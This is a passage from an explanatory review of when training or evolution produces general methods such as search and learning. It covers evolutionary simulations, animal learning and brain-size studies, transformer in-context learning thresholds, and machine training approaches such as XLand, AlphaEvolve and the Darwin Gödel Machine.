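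The toy model leaves this out because it assumes that training can jump straight to the best x. Suppose a search needs 100 bits of machinery before it does anything, so f(x) = 100 + x². Search is then worthwhile only if there are more than 20 instances. Even then, the first 100 bits bring no improvement by themselves, so a gradual process might never add them. But some searches have parts that are useful on their own. A rough sense of which chess positions are good already helps a player who looks one move ahead, and looking two moves ahead can then improve on that. Larger networks may also make search easier to reach, because they can implement a wider range of algorithms.

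### Does gradient descent make search less likely?

Critics of the compression argument say that its proponents confuse short programs with efficient ones. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order, which for a long list would take longer than the age of the universe. Human programmers often choose short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. A network in training has a fixed amount of computation for each pass, spread over a fixed number of layers, and gains nothing by leaving any of it unused. Any computation it uses to evaluate options it then rejects could have gone into better heuristics. Gradient descent should therefore produce the best approximate answer available with that amount of computation, which may look nothing like a search.

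One reply is that a network could learn a mixture of heuristics and search, like the one built into AlphaGo. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* argues that systems in the real world use search only for local purposes, such as planning a trip from London to Edinburgh. Such a system has no single objective that it optimises throughout its existence.

Defenders of the compression argument also point to human inventions. People designed steam engines without generations of selection for engine design, and it is hard to see how they could have done so with stored heuristics alone. Critics answer that human success owes more to language and accumulated culture than to individual search. They also cite AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II at a very high level, probably without comparing many possible actions before each move.

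Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. The critics mean a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best one, while their opponents mean any general method that accepts a wide range of problems and returns solutions. Human experts fit the second description much better, since they may consider only a few dozen options and rely on analogy and abstraction for the rest. The argument from fixed computation is convincing against brute-force search within one pass through a network, but much weaker against an efficient general method or a system that can do more computation by writing out more steps. It also doesn't apply to brains, which develop from a compressed genome and can think for longer about a hard problem.

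### How learning can make a solution findable

The same reachability problem arises in evolution when a trait is useless until all its parts are in place. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning could help, even though offspring do not genetically inherit what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested this idea in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* by simulating organisms, each with a small neural network of 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements of these connections brings any benefit.

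Each connection has a gene that comes in three forms. One makes the connection, another leaves it out, and the third installs a switch. During its life, an organism tries random settings of its switches and keeps the settings if they produce the right network. An organism with 15 correct genes and five switches has a 1 in 32 chance of finding the right network on each try, but one with even a single wrong gene can never find it.

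Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection can't favour partial progress towards all 20. With learning, any organism whose fixed genes are all correct has a chance of success, and the chance is better when it has fewer switches left to learn. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The population with learning found the right network after far fewer than a million organisms had lived, while evolution without learning never found it.

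Mating is a further obstacle. Even if an organism without switches had all 20 genes right, its offspring would probably inherit a mixture that didn't work. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that it would have, on average, fewer than one offspring with the right network. With learning, the average rises above one because offspring can learn the settings their genes leave open, so the combination can spread.

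Selection removed the wrong genes, but many of the switches remained. Hinton and Nowlan point out that there is very little pressure to replace the last few, because an organism can set a handful of switches almost immediately. The organisms in the simulation come close to being optimisers in the narrow sense, because they try options and recognise the one that succeeds. Hinton and Nowlan note that learning can guide evolution only if organisms can already recognise success, so some traits now fixed by genes may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors pursued through their behaviour.

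Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme case. If a path of small improvements usually leads to useful traits, the effect is of little interest, and they concede that nobody knows how often such paths exist in nature. Learning can also slow evolution down if it helps poorly adapted animals most, because it then hides genetic differences that selection would otherwise act on. The review *Evolutionary ecology of learning* reports an experiment with fruit flies that gave the first direct evidence that learning can both speed up and slow down evolution.

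### When animals evolve to learn

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation the right answer never changes, so genes could in principle supply all of it. The usual explanation of why animals keep the ability to learn is that the right answer does change. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises a 1991 proposal by the biologist David Stephens that learning is an advantage when events change from one generation to the next but are regular within a generation. Learning has no advantage if nothing changes, because an inherited response does as well without the effort, or if everything changes from day to day, because past experience is then no guide.

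Suppose that an inherited preference for one food is right in 70 per cent of generations. An animal that learns chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, but learning reduces its fitness by as much as a drop of 5 percentage points in accuracy would. Selection favours the learner, because its effective accuracy is 85 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the inherited preference. Selection would instead favour the inherited preference if the same food were best in 95 per cent of generations, or if experience were so unreliable that learners chose correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

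Dunlap and Stephens (2009) studied this question in fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, at a time when biologists had little firm evidence about how learning evolves. Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), describes a 30-generation experiment that varied how reliably a fly's experience indicated the best action and how far the best action stayed the same. As the theory predicts, the combination of the two determined whether the flies evolved to learn or to rely on an unlearned response.

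A second experiment in the thesis tested which cues flies would evolve to learn about over 40 generations. Flies from environments with reliable smells became better at learning about smells than about colours, and reliable colours had the opposite effect. Dunlap and Stephens (2014) proposed a model of such specialised learning in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* and tested it by experimental evolution. Selection for learning can therefore produce an ability that works well in one domain and poorly in another, rather than general competence.

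Learning ability can change quickly under direct selection. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, researchers trained parasitic wasps by letting them lay eggs against a yellow or a blue background. They bred only from females that chose the same colour a day later. Within ten generations, learning had improved in the four selected lines, while four control lines showed no consistent change. But *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that a similar attempt to select fruit flies for learning about smells changed only how the flies climbed.

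Learning ability can also trade off against other useful traits. Flies that researchers selected to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age slowly, became worse at learning, according to *Evolutionary ecology of learning*. Such trade-offs may explain why wild flies learn less well than they could evolve to.

### How many tasks does a network need before it learns a general method?

Researchers have studied a similar question in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer can learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks a transformer must be trained on before it can learn tasks outside its training set in this way.

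Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. To produce an output, the researchers multiplied each of eight inputs by the matching hidden number, then added up the results and some random noise. The network saw up to 16 examples in turn, each with eight inputs and one output, and had to predict every output from the examples before it. The researchers trained each network on a fixed set of tasks but used fresh inputs every time.

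A network could succeed by memorising the training tasks and averaging their predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. It could also use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden numbers from the examples and works for any task of this kind. Memorising gives the lower training loss because only the memorised tasks come up in training.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks memorised those tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Just below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵), more training on the same tasks made a network less like ridge regression, while above the threshold it made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower loss.

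Variety favours the general method here, as in the toy model, but for a different reason. In the toy model, search is favoured because it performs better on the training instances. Ridge regression performs slightly worse on the training tasks, so its success probably comes from the network's inductive bias. It also works only because every task shares the same form. Ridge regression is a formula that can be computed without search, so a network that learns it is not necessarily a learned optimiser.

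Raventós and colleagues also varied the networks and the tasks. For tasks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden numbers, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. It therefore rose only in proportion to how many hidden numbers each task had, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers raised it. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. These results suggest that a network with more room to memorise needs a greater variety of tasks before it generalises.

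A general method can also disappear later in training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data that the models could handle either by learning from the input (in-context learning) or by storing answers in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to stored answers while the training loss continued to fall. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. Raventós and colleagues saw a similar pattern below their threshold, where networks approached ridge regression early in training and later moved away from it.

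Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both findings as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They compare a memorising method M with a general method G. With T for the number of training steps, the log of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γT^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

In the first term, ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with memorising. The second term penalises complexity. K_M and K_G are the compressed lengths of the two methods, and K_M grows with the number of tasks because the memoriser must store them all. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. The predicted output is a blend of the two methods' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising. The weights are equal when η is zero, and memorising has about 95 per cent of the weight when η is 3.

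Early in training T is small, so the penalty outweighs the first term and selection favours the general method, which is simpler. The first term grows as training goes on, and memorising may eventually overtake the general method because it fits the training tasks better.

Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which memorising takes over:

T* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) ÷ (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

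More tasks make the memoriser more complex and also reduce its advantage in loss, ΔL, so the changeover comes disproportionately later. With enough tasks, the two methods give nearly the same answers, so ΔL approaches zero and the general method could last however long training continues.

With only those three constants to fit, the formula closely matched the networks in three kinds of task. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97 per cent of the variation in their predictions. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings in which two methods explain nearly all of the networks' behaviour, and fitted the formula only to the kinds of sequence the networks saw in training. Their measure of complexity is also a rough stand-in for how hard a method is for a transformer to implement.

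Raventós and colleagues found that, above the threshold number of tasks, longer training only brought a network closer to the general method, even after two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, having observed a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Their evidence comes mainly from a different problem, in which the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn, so it doesn't directly overturn the earlier result. The drift might also be too slow to show up in two million steps.

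Wider networks memorised more in these experiments, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell as width increased. Larger models may therefore need more varied training to keep a general method. Nobody knows how to divide a large text corpus into tasks and count them, so the thresholds cannot be converted into a figure for language models. But Raventós and colleagues conclude that more data is not enough by itself, because networks below the threshold got worse at learning new tasks when given extra data of the same kind.

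## What selection pressures produced general intelligence in animals?

Biologists mostly credit four pressures: changeable surroundings, food that is hard to obtain, life in groups, and learning from others. They usually test these ideas against brain size, because a skull is far easier to measure than an animal's ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks. Brain size is only a rough guide to that ability, so this evidence is indirect.

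### The main hypotheses

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that the function of cognition is to help organisms deal with complex environments. The palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts argues that repeated swings in climate and habitat favoured flexible behaviour in human ancestors over adaptation to any single habitat. On this view, brain size should have increased most where conditions varied most. In models of when learning evolves, conditions must also stay predictable enough for experience to be useful.

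Foraging hypotheses propose that the difficulty of finding and eating food drove brain growth. Leaves are easy to find, but fruit is patchy, ripens at different times and often has a protective skin, so a fruit eater gains more from memory and flexible behaviour than a leaf eater does. If so, fruit eaters should have larger brains than leaf eaters, or brain size should increase with the size of the area an animal has to search.

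According to the social brain hypothesis, intelligence evolved to deal with other members of the group. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* presents one version, in which predators make it safer for primates to live in larger groups, life in larger groups takes more cognition, and more cognition takes a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. In this version, skill at solving problems about food is a by-product. If the hypothesis is right, species with larger groups or more complicated relationships should have larger brains.

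In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that brains evolved to store and manage information, including information learned from others. If so, species with larger brains should also rely more on social learning, live in larger groups and have longer childhoods. Under some conditions, brain size and shared knowledge can increase each other, because a bigger brain holds more of what the group knows, and more shared knowledge makes a bigger brain more useful. This could explain why the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) more than tripled in size within a few million years.

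The social and cultural hypotheses both predict that brain size rises with group size, so finding that correlation would not tell them apart.

### Diet and social life in primates

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, fruit eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf eaters (KPBS, 2017). Group size and mating system explained none of the differences in brain size.

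DeCasien explains in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that two earlier studies prompted the work. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species where several males and several females mate within one group. Both results were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. The hypothesis can fit either result unless researchers decide beforehand which mating systems count as complex.

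Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, object that the usual statistical method treats each species as if its brain had adapted instantly to its present way of life. Their own method lets adaptation take time. Let y be the logarithm of brain size and θ its best value for a given diet and social life. Apart from the effect of changes in body size, y then follows

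dy = −α(y − θ)dt + random change

so a species covers half the distance to its optimum in a time of ln 2 ÷ α, on average. The method uses the diets and mating systems a lineage probably had in the past as well as the present ones.

In a model of 128 primate species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Suppose one lineage had always lived in groups with several breeding males and females, while in another each male's range had always overlapped those of several solitary females. If neither ate mainly leaves, the model predicts that the first would have brains three times as large after the 73 million years of primate history. It also predicts that doubling group size would make brains 2.7 per cent smaller over the same period, though this effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. The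 kind of relationships in a group may therefore matter more to brain size than the number of animals in it.

Grabowski and colleagues also suggest that a switch to eating leaves may have shrunk brains, whereas earlier researchers thought that eating fruit had enlarged them. Leaf eaters need a large gut, which uses energy that could otherwise go to the brain. The size of the effect on brain size is very uncertain. In species with several breeding males and females per group, the estimated change was −0.67 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.54.

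*Whatever you want*, a 2019 study, found that inconsistent results are normal in this field. It also points out that causation could run the other way, since an animal that evolved a large brain for some other reason would need richer food. Evolutionary histories may differ between groups of animals too. According to *Why big brains?* (2021), brain size appears to follow ecology in carnivores but is linked to both ecology and social life in primates.

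### Tests of self-control

In 2014, MacLean and colleagues tested behaviour directly by giving two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species (*The comparative science of "self-control"*). In one, an animal learned to find food in one place, then saw it moved to another and had to search there. In the other, it learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of reaching straight for the food.

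Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success on inhibitory control tests, and group size was a poor one. Species with more varied diets also did better, particularly among primates, according to the review *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*. These results favour the foraging hypotheses over the social ones.

However, the sample contained very few birds, as *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports cylinder-task results for more species, which performed like great apes despite having much smaller brains. Absolute brain size is therefore a bad way to compare distantly related animals.

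*Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalyses the 2014 data and reaches a different conclusion. Only monkeys and apes did better than chance in the task with the moved food, which the paper takes as evidence that self-control evolved for social life. But the comparison includes 14 species of monkeys and apes, three birds and one rodent. With so few species outside the primates, a failure to beat chance is weak evidence that non-primates lack the ability.

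Both tasks also measure only whether an animal can hold back a movement. This ability has many uses, but an animal could be good at it without being good at much else.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparisons between species can't separate the effects of a larger brain from those of everything else that differs between them. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues, who published their first results in 2013, instead bred guppies for brain size. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* describes how they started with three stocks of 75 pairs and bred one line for larger brains and one for smaller brains from each stock. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let every pair produce at least two clutches first. They then compared each parent's brain with the size expected for its body length, and bred from the offspring of the 20 per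 cent of pairs with the largest or smallest relative brain size.

*Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation, lines of fish selected for large and small brains differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. Selection can therefore change brain size quickly when the variation already exists. When the fish lived with predators, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference to the survival of males.

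The large brains came with less gut tissue, and Kotrschal (2015) found that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. Their digestion was no more efficient, so it did not make up for the smaller gut. The benefits for learning were limited. When 96 females from the seventh generation were tested on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, learning strategy did not differ between the lines.

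### Simulating human brain growth

Nobody can repeat human evolution as an experiment, so some researchers simulate it. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a model to find which ecological and social challenges could make a human-sized brain a net advantage. González-Forero's later paper, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), puts this model into a framework that models evolution and individual development together.

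The later model reproduces the increase in brain size from australopithecines, early hominins with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to modern humans. Selection in the model acts directly on the number of follicles, the structures in the ovary that hold eggs, rather than on brain size. The brain evolves to be larger because ecology, and possibly culture, link its size to the number of follicles late in development. In Lande's equation, selection on one trait can also change another that varies with it, but in this model the link comes from an explicit account of how the body develops.

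If the model is right, there may have been no direct selection for brain size, so the usual question of what a larger brain was good for needs rewording. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compares the model's predicted brain and body sizes with data for six hominin species. This is a stricter test than a correlation, but a good fit would not rule out other, untried models.

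### Why high intelligence is rare

A large brain needs a lot of energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's resting energy in adults and about 66 per cent at its peak in childhood, according to figures that Grabowski and colleagues cite. Large-brained primates and carnivores also tend to develop slowly and have fewer offspring. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that learning is worth less to an animal likely to die young, because it has less time to use what it has learned. For many animals, inherited responses serve the same purpose with fewer resources.

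These costs can also stop later improvements. If a mutation that improves learning fails to spread, selection cannot favour other mutations that depend on it.

Even so, complex learning, memory and tool use evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Apes are less useful as evidence of separate evolution, because they share most of their evolutionary history with humans.

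Octopuses are evidence against some of the hypotheses above, because they are intelligent even though most of them live alone and die within a few years. Social life and a long childhood therefore cannot be necessary for every kind of animal intelligence.

Independent evolution makes it less likely that getting from the first nervous systems to the abilities of a crow took extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited their nervous systems, and perhaps some less obvious feature that made later intelligence possible, from the same ancestor. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had.

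It is also possible that the brains of crows and octopuses work in a way that could never be extended to human abilities, much as a chess program can't be extended to most other tasks. Shulman's slides list the remaining possibilities: the last stretch to human-level intelligence was easy too, it required a very unlikely step, or the common ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible nervous system. No other lineage has reached that level, but this doesn't settle whether the last stretch was hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from doing so.

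### Was intelligence likely to evolve?

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that because unguided evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom examine two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution's success shows the problem cannot be extremely hard, and the second is that engineers could run an evolutionary process on fast enough computers. Both assume that evolution was reasonably likely to succeed.

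The existence of humans does not establish that intelligence is likely to evolve on a planet with life. Whether it evolves on most such planets or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how likely it is lives on a planet where it did. This is called an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of everyone who exists. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads but had a 1 per cent chance after tails, so she should assign heads a probability of 100/101.

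Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails would create a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence from her room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution of intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm almost any biological evidence. This is hard to accept, and the same reasoning implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

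Under the self-sampling assumption, the existence of clever crows and octopuses is evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, even after allowing for the selection effect. Any intelligent species will find that its own ancestors became intelligent, but it need not find other clever animals on the same planet.

The timing of evolution is evidence of the same kind. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that there is no reason to expect intelligence to typically take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, it would probably have appeared earlier on Earth. Carter concluded that it probably takes much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

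The same model limits how many very unlikely steps there could have been. Say that Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, and that intelligence needed n steps in order, each of which would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. Among the rare planets that succeed, the share that do so as early as Earth is about

(4.4 ÷ 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

The economist Robin Hanson calculated that this is 21 per cent for seven steps, and for 20 it is about 1 per cent. Hundreds of such steps are therefore very unlikely, but seven are compatible with the evidence. The model also implies that probably at most one of them occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. However, it limits only the number of steps, and even a single step could be almost impossible.

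### How much computation did evolution use?

Even a process that was likely to succeed might have needed an enormous number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to repeat those trials. They count 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiply by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. They estimate that simulating a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since the simplest neuron models they mention need about one operation per second per neuron, which would give 10³⁴.

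Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to narrow that range.

Ajeya Cotra made a better-known estimate in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Epoch AI explains that the report treats computation as the main bottleneck to transformative AI. Cotra multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ operations per second for all animals together, to get 10⁴¹ operations. The 10²⁵ figure is about one operation per second for every neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's count. She meant the total as an upper bound and gave it a weight of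 only 10 per cent in her final forecast, according to Sempere (2022) in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*.

Sempere objects that the formula covers only nervous systems, whereas rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. This could take much more computation than the formula implies. Shulman and Bostrom had argued that a simplified environment would probably be enough, and might work better if its designers built it to reward reasoning.

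Outside estimates for the largest AI training runs up to 2025 are around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, at least 10¹⁴ times fewer than Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹. A million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

Part of this gap probably exists because gradient descent is a better method of producing intelligence, since it doesn't have to wait for helpful mutations. But the gap also reflects what the two figures count. Most of the 10⁴¹ operations are animals using their brains to live, and selection gets very little information from each life, mainly how many offspring the animal left. The figure for a training run leaves out the work people did to design the network and the training method.

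Language models also learn from text written by people, who had already evolved intelligence and built up knowledge over thousands of years. Evolution had no comparable source. The models' success is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve, since they might learn a great deal from human writing even if evolution would almost never produce an intelligent species.

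## Which training conditions have produced general competence in machines?

The most generally competent machines so far are language models, which learned to predict an enormous range of human text and were then trained on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers have proposed two other methods that would depend less on human data. One gives an agent a single reward in a very rich environment, and the other automatically generates an endless supply of tasks. Both have produced capable agents, but mostly in games and simulations.

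### Training on every task or on some of them

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts two ways of building a machine that can do many things. Developers can train it on every task they want it to do, or train it on some tasks so that its skills carry over to others with little or no extra training. Human skills carry over in this way. For example, people can write software even though their ancestors were never selected for that ability.

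Ngo expects task-by-task training to struggle with jobs such as running a company, because each attempt takes years and nobody can supply enough examples. He tells Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that a system can get by on memorised heuristics in a narrow domain, but needs something more when environments vary widely, examples are scarce or tasks last for weeks. The small transformers that switched to ridge regression once they had enough training tasks are a simple example of a system moving beyond memorisation.

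### A single reward in a rich environment

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They claim that one simple reward in a complicated world would produce perception, memory, language and social skill, because an agent without them would get less reward. This goes further than saying that some reward exists for every ability, which is trivial because a designer could reward an agent for each correct sentence.

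"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. The paper therefore suggests that the choice of reward would matter little to whether general abilities develop. It also conjectures that an agent that learns well enough by trial and error would acquire such abilities in practice.

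"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as its main evidence. AlphaZero's only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet it discovered new openings and learned to balance attack against defence. But it learned Go, chess and shogi in separate training runs, so in Ngo's terms it was trained on each task.

Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, which is probably the biggest practical problem with the idea. An agent can stumble on simple behaviour, such as picking up a pebble on a beach, but not on something as complex as founding a corporation. They answer that an agent can also learn by predicting what it will observe and by watching others. That is reasonable, but it means much of the learning would come from signals other than the reward.

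An essay in TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and says its proponents repeat it without offering specific evidence. The criticism has some force, because if an agent failed to become intelligent, a defender could always say that its environment was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues against using a single number as the reward. Agents usually have several aims, and adding them up with fixed weights can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose an animal can choose between three ways of life, which score 10 for food and 0 for safety, 0 for food and 10 for safety, or 4 for each. With a weight of w on food and 1 − w on safety, the compromise always scores 4, while the better of the extremes scores at least 5. No choice of weights would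 favour the compromise, even if the animal needs at least 3 of each to survive. However, this is an argument only against weighted sums. A reward equal to the smaller of the two scores is also a single number, and it would favour the compromise.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain avoidance, although evolution selects only for reproductive fitness. They take this as evidence that intelligence needs several objectives. It also supports a version of the original claim, because a single base objective produced intelligent animals with many objectives of their own.

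*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, can't capture some tasks. For example, suppose an agent sets ten switches in turn and must set them either all up or all down. If both options earn the maximum reward, then up and down must earn the same at every switch, so any mixture earns the maximum too. This doesn't refute Silver and colleagues, who say their hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward, not whether a reward can express every goal.

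### Learning to learn across many tasks

In 2016 two groups, one led by Yan Duan and the other by Jane Wang, trained recurrent networks to learn new tasks from experience. Each network received its previous action and reward as inputs and kept its memory from one attempt to the next. A reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights across many related tasks. The researchers froze the weights during testing, so any improvement on a new task had to come from the network's memory.

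Duan and colleagues reported in *RL²* that such a network did nearly as well on slot-machine problems as methods mathematicians had designed for those problems. It also learned to explore a maze on its first attempt and use what it had seen on the next. Wang and colleagues found in *Learning to reinforcement learn* that the procedure a network learned could differ from the algorithm that trained it. Both groups tested their networks on new tasks from the same narrow families as the training tasks.

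In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues for automating much more of the process. In his view, most researchers are looking for the separate building blocks of intelligence, which somebody would eventually have to combine. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns both the network's design and the learning algorithm, and generates the training environments. As evidence, he cites computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones from around 2012. He also cites natural evolution as proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence, although he calls the computation it needed unfathomable.

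The history since 2019 fits neither of his paths neatly. People designed the transformer and chose what it should predict, but they did not have to combine dozens of separately engineered modules for planning, memory and language.

Clune considers generating environments the hardest and least studied part. An agent stops learning from a fixed set of tasks once it has mastered them, and it learns nothing from tasks that are far too hard. POET, an early program from his group, generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard.

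DeepMind applied this idea on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 generated worlds. The goal of a game might be to bring two objects together or to stay out of an opponent's sight. A selection procedure kept adjusting the mix of tasks to suit each agent's current ability. The final agents earned at least some reward on nearly all of the human-designed test games, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that were absent from training.

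*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) combined XLand with learning to learn. The agent, a transformer with a memory of its earlier attempts, had several tries at each unfamiliar problem and improved about as quickly as human players did. Varied tasks and a well-chosen curriculum produced skill that carried over to new tasks, but only within XLand, where all tasks share the same physics, controls and kinds of object.

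### Evolutionary search with language models

Since the early 2020s, researchers have built evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes the variants. Random mutation nearly always breaks a computer program, but a language model can write variants that are likely to run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues (2025), starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. The agent edits its own software, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. The system keeps an archive of working versions and can build on any of them, even one that scored badly, because it may lead to a better one. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model's weights never changed, so all the improvement came from better tools and working methods.

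Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies a similar search to algorithms. Language models propose changes to programs, and an automatic test scores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), DeepMind researchers used gradient descent to train a neural network that served as the learning rule for a population of agents. They adjusted the rule according to how well the agents performed. A rule discovered on Atari games outperformed human-designed rules on those games and also worked on games outside its training set. Adding more varied environments produced a better rule. This is good evidence for part of Clune's programme, although people still chose the environments.

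A smaller experiment tried to remove the designed reward. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, had a language model write code to free up storage space on simulated computers, and trained it only on attempts that gained space. The model improved at this one narrow skill. In one lineage, the average gain per run rose from 5.2 to 18.1 gigabytes after the first round of training, then reached only 25.6 gigabytes by the thirteenth version. Storage space is itself a proxy for survival, and the prompts included an instruction to look for it, although the researchers say that this selection makes it impossible to optimise for a proxy.

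AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are evidence that evolutionary search can extend competence when an automatic test exists. They don't show that it can create general competence from nothing, since both start with a language model that can already program.

### Broad prediction followed by reinforcement learning

A language model gets most of its breadth from pre-training, in which gradient descent adjusts it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The collection contains proofs, recipes, arguments and computer code, so this single objective covers a huge number of tasks without anyone having to list them. For instance, a model can predict the last line of a worked calculation more easily if it can do the calculation.

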